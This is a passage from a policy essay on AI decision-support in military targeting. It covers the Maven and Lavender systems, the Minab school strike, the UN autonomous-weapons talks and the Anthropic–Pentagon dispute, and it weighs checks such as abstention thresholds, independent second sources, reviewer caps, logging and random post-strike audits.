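According to Small Wars Journal, the update may relax the judgment requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The same memorandum orders standard testing methods for high-security AI systems, and the test results could help reviewers if they receive them. The 90 days ended in early September, but there is no public sign of a revised directive.

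A Senate bill would go further than the directive in one respect. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgment. Maven is used for planning, so this clause could cover decision-support systems. It would also be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. But the bill doesn't define the judgment either, and an officer who approves a file in 20 seconds could claim to have exercised it. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses raised this problem in Congress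 on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### The UN talks after November

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the review conference in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding agreement, but the conference ended on 21 November without doing so.

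The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. A campaign group counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said it could be viewed positively or negatively.

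Even the treaty that the seven countries wanted would probably not have covered Maven or Lavender. The experts' December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), concerns weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon falls outside that description if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer checks very little.

Some of the draft's measures would still suit decision-support systems well. Under the draft, states should limit the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, reduce bias in data, counter automation bias, and test weapons in realistic simulations. They must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. A later draft, from July 2026, required that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the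 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The ICRC thought that draft good enough to start negotiations but objected that it didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank stays a military object, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still has the bus on its target list will attack the wrong people. An old entry in a target database creates the same problem.

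The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that a few delegations had pushed through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said at the same meeting that states should decide for themselves how to control such weapons. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. Under these interpretations, states could sign the text without changing how they review targets.

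Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls on states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes people who review Maven's recommendations, but training can't give them evidence that is missing from the file.

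### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not plan such uses but wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. It held that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and that a private company should not be able to veto a military operation.

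Anthropic argued to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Crootof finds this credible because military contractors normally have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and usually don't have to pay for the damage that defects cause. She calls the supply-chain-risk label "ludicrous" and sees it as punishment meant to deter other companies.

Anthropic's warning is somewhat credible because it is about a product the company sells. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, and its warning does not include an error rate. Newer models have since replaced the ones the two sides were arguing about, so the claim would need new tests anyway.

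The Pentagon has a point that suppliers should not decide how the military uses their models. A supplier's terms can change with its management or its need for money, and a military that dislikes them can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Crootof herself argues that private companies should not have to guard against misuse. The appeals court left the Pentagon's label in place in September, and Maven now runs on other companies' models.

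The dispute had little to do with the errors that human reviewers miss. Neither of Anthropic's limits barred Claude from summarising intelligence for a strike that an officer would approve, and Claude was doing that kind of work in Maven when the Iran war began. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the file on the Minab school could have gone through the same steps.

### The civilian-harm staff

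The United States had employees whose job was to prevent such strikes. In August 2022, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI tools. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people across the department and set up institutions to put the policy into practice. Crootof writes that under Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions.

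These specialists could keep no-strike lists up to date, compare mistakes from different wars and bring in knowledge of how civilians live in an area, which an officer with a target file can't do. Crootof also reports that as special operations forces in Afghanistan harmed civilians at a lower rate, a larger share of their missions succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that protecting civilians usually conflicts with military effectiveness. It doesn't prove that protecting civilians makes an army more effective, because better intelligence could have caused both improvements.

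Nobody can say whether the full staff of 166 would have saved the school in Minab. With 13,000 targets in 38 days, each person would have had about two to check per day if they had all done nothing else. That is a manageable load, but most of them had other work.

### Letting the software decline

Neither the law nor the directive requires particular technical checks, so armed forces have to choose them. One option is abstention, where the software gives no recommendation if its confidence is below a set level. This mostly catches errors in cases that the software can rate as uncertain, such as a blurred image of a truck or a name that matches two people.

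In a hypothetical example, software assesses 1,000 files. It assigns 98% confidence to its assessments of 600 files, 85% to 300 and 60% to the remaining 100, and these confidence levels are well calibrated.

| Rule | Files judged by software | Errors among them | Files left to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything | 1,000 | 97 | 0 |
| Abstain below 70% | 900 | 57 | 100 |
| Abstain below 90% | 600 | 12 | 400 |

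The strictest rule removes 85 of the 97 errors from the software's output, but analysts then have to handle 400 files. At half an hour each, that is 200 hours on the hardest cases, where analysts probably make more mistakes than usual. If they approve the files in a hurry, many of the 85 errors will come back.

The evidence that abstention works is thin for targeting but good for factual questions, where asking a model twice and discarding inconsistent answers reduced errors. The rule also fails when confidence is wrong. The Air Force program that was right 25% of the time reported 90% confidence, which would have passed the strictest test in the table. An army that relies on abstention therefore has to keep comparing stated confidence with results from recent, verified cases. Abstention would not have helped at Minab either if the software read the false entry correctly, because the error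 in the entry would not have lowered the software's confidence.

### A source the software did not use

A second source catches false records and wrong conclusions that look sound on the evidence in the file, which abstention can't do. For a building, the second source might be a public map, a school's website or a recent picture. For a person, it might be someone who knows him, or video that shows who is carrying the phone.

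The second source has to be independent of the data the software used. In the earlier example of human review, a reviewer with independent information cut the share of civilians among the approved names from 52% to 20%. Suppose that for half of the files, the "independent" report only copies what the software has already used, although the paperwork still shows two sources for every name. The reviewer rejects none of the names in those files, and approves 594 civilians and 855 combatants in total, so 41% of the approved names are civilians.

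Intelligence reports often repeat the same information, since several agencies can report one informant's claim. On the *Vincennes*, many people believed the aircraft was an F-14 because they had heard it from the same operator. A rule that requires two sources should therefore also require a record of where each got its information.

The evidence for requiring a second source comes mainly from probability and from cases. No published trial compares targeting with and without this requirement. But the probability argument is simple, and the public traces of the Minab school show that useful sources can exist even when the official database is wrong. The Pentagon's reported changes to Maven also bring more public information into targeting.

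The time and resources needed to check a target vary greatly. Looking up a fixed building takes minutes and could happen months before a war. Following a man to confirm who he is may occupy a drone and its crew for several days. In a village without internet access, there may be no second source, and the attacker must decide whether to strike on one source or leave the target alone. A rule that kept every uncertain target without a second source off the list would give the most protection to civilians in poorly documented places.

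### Tests for each population

Testing software separately on each group can reveal a pattern of errors that nobody can see in a single file. If the software wrongly marks speakers of one dialect twice as often as speakers of other dialects, each mistake may look like bad luck. The test results show where the software should not be used, or where it needs a different threshold and more review.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recommend testing decision-support systems under different operating conditions and telling users where the systems perform badly. They warn against using software built for one dialect of Arabic to judge the mood of the whole Middle East. They also note that an image-recognition program that learns to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks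 different. They add that operators can't always see when performance has dropped.

They also want commanders to restrict language models to a defined set of tasks. In some companies' early demonstrations, a single assistant identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to vehicles. Nobody can test such a product on every combination of task and population. A model that only translates intercepts in three named dialects is much easier to test, and the software can reject intercepts in any other dialect.

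There is strong evidence that performance varies by dialect and place, but it is unclear whether armies would act on test results. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, argues that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it. This is probably right, since base rates differ and no test can cover every group. Testing is still useful. If it cuts the share of civilians wrongly marked in a community of 50,000 civilians from 2% to 1%, 500 fewer people are on the list.

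Such tests are hard to run because they need more than 2,000 confirmed civilians from each group. Swapping only the name or dialect in otherwise identical files is much easier, but it misses bias that enters through proxies such as prepaid phone cards.

### A limit on targets per reviewer

People also miss errors they could have caught with more time. A cap on how many targets one person may approve in a shift addresses this. Wood and Rebera argue that human judgment is a finite resource, and that having a person in the loop does not mean they can intervene when necessary.

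The table gives the number of reviewers needed for the reported pace of the Iran war, if each works a 12-hour shift and one person checks each target.

| Time per target | 340 targets a day (average) | 1,000 targets a day (first day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 57 | 167 |

These numbers are not large for the US military. In exercises, a cell of 20 people matched the Iraq war's staff of more than 2,000. A team that size could spend two hours on each of 120 targets a day. A tenth of the old staff, or 200 people, could have spent two hours on each target on the first day in Iran. Planners could also have done much of the work before the war. So a cap need not slow a large military much if the military keeps some of the staff that the software has freed. Shanahan discovered that finding experienced people is harder than paying for them.

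There is no direct evidence for any particular cap, since the aircraft experiment compared only seven seconds with ten. The better argument for a cap is that reviewers need time to consult a second source, so it makes most sense when combined with that check. On its own, a cap may only give reviewers more time to reread the same false entry.

The UN draft would have states limit how many attacks an autonomous weapon may make by itself. No equivalent limit exists for attacks that an officer approves on software's recommendation, though an officer who has 20 seconds per file may add little control.

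### Logs that show what the reviewer saw

A log helps investigators find the step where an error entered and check whether other target files share it, but it can't prevent an error in the strike it records. For each target, a useful log would contain the software version, the data the software received and how old they were, its output and confidence, what appeared on the reviewer's screen, and how long the file stayed open.

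Such a record could resolve several open questions about Minab. It would show whether Maven found the school in a database search or only displayed a target that planners had already chosen, and whether a language model left out the date of the last review. It could also show whether AI had any part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The *Vincennes* case is the best evidence that records matter. Without the ship's recorded data, investigators might have blamed the machine for an error that people made.

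Automatic logging takes little time, and storing the logs costs little compared with a missile. Armed forces still have reasons to hesitate, because logs can reveal sources and methods to an enemy who steals them and can expose officers to blame or prosecution. A reviewer who knows that the log records how long a file is open may also leave it open while doing something else. For the logs to be useful outside the chain of command, they would have to go to a body with permission to read them, such as an inspector general or a committee of Congress.

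### Random audits after strikes

Most investigations start with a complaint, a news report or a video, so they miss strikes that nobody reports. They also can't produce an error rate, because nobody knows how the investigated strikes compare with the rest. A random sample of all strikes can include unreported ones and be used to estimate an error rate.

If investigators drew 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at random and found that three had been civilian, the estimated error rate would be 1%. The plausible range would be about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 27 to 375 sites in the whole campaign. Even that range would be far more informative than the current public record. With a larger sample, investigators could compare error rates between regions, types of target, or strikes with and without an AI recommendation, although differences between easy and hard targets would still complicate the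 last comparison.

An audit mainly catches errors that recur, such as those from a database that is out of date for a whole province. It comes too late for the people already hit, but it can protect others if the results reach target planners within days. After Minab, the results apparently did not reach planners that quickly.

The reported check of Lavender's list shows that sampling is possible in wartime, but the definition of a correct name may have been too loose, and the army used the result as a reason to check less. To avoid these problems, auditors would need to define a lawful target in advance, use sources that the targeting staff did not use, and be independent of the command that ordered the strikes. The main practical obstacle is access, since investigators may have only satellite images and phone interviews for strikes in enemy territory. Where they can't determine what a site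 was, they should report it as unknown instead of counting it as military.

### When delay costs lives

Commanders object that every check takes time, and that people die during the delay. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and troops under attack can't wait for a second source. The objection is serious, and the law allows for it by requiring only feasible precautions.

The strength of this objection depends on the target and on the accuracy of the list. In an invented example, a list has 100 suspected mobile launchers, 99 of them real, and each wrong strike would kill five civilians. A half-hour check would catch the one mistake and save five people. But if one real launcher in ten fires during the delay and kills two people on average, the delay would lead to about 20 deaths, and the commander would be right to skip the check. If only 80 of the 100 were real, the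 delay would lead to 16 deaths, but a check that caught 16 of the 20 mistakes would save 80 people. A commander therefore can't use the objection without some idea of the list's accuracy, which armed forces have not published.

The objection is usually weak for buildings, because they don't move. The White House said that US forces struck 1,450 industrial targets in Iran. Some industrial targets are urgent, like a factory about to ship missiles. But a military can check most fixed targets before the fighting starts, and planners had years to look at the school in Minab. It can also recheck targets shortly before launch.

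A mistaken strike also wastes a missile and a crew's time, and leaves the real target standing. Supporters of faster targeting count the lives that speed may save by shortening a war, so a fair comparison should also count these losses. When time really is short, a military can have more people review each target's file at once, or save its slowest checks for targets that can wait.
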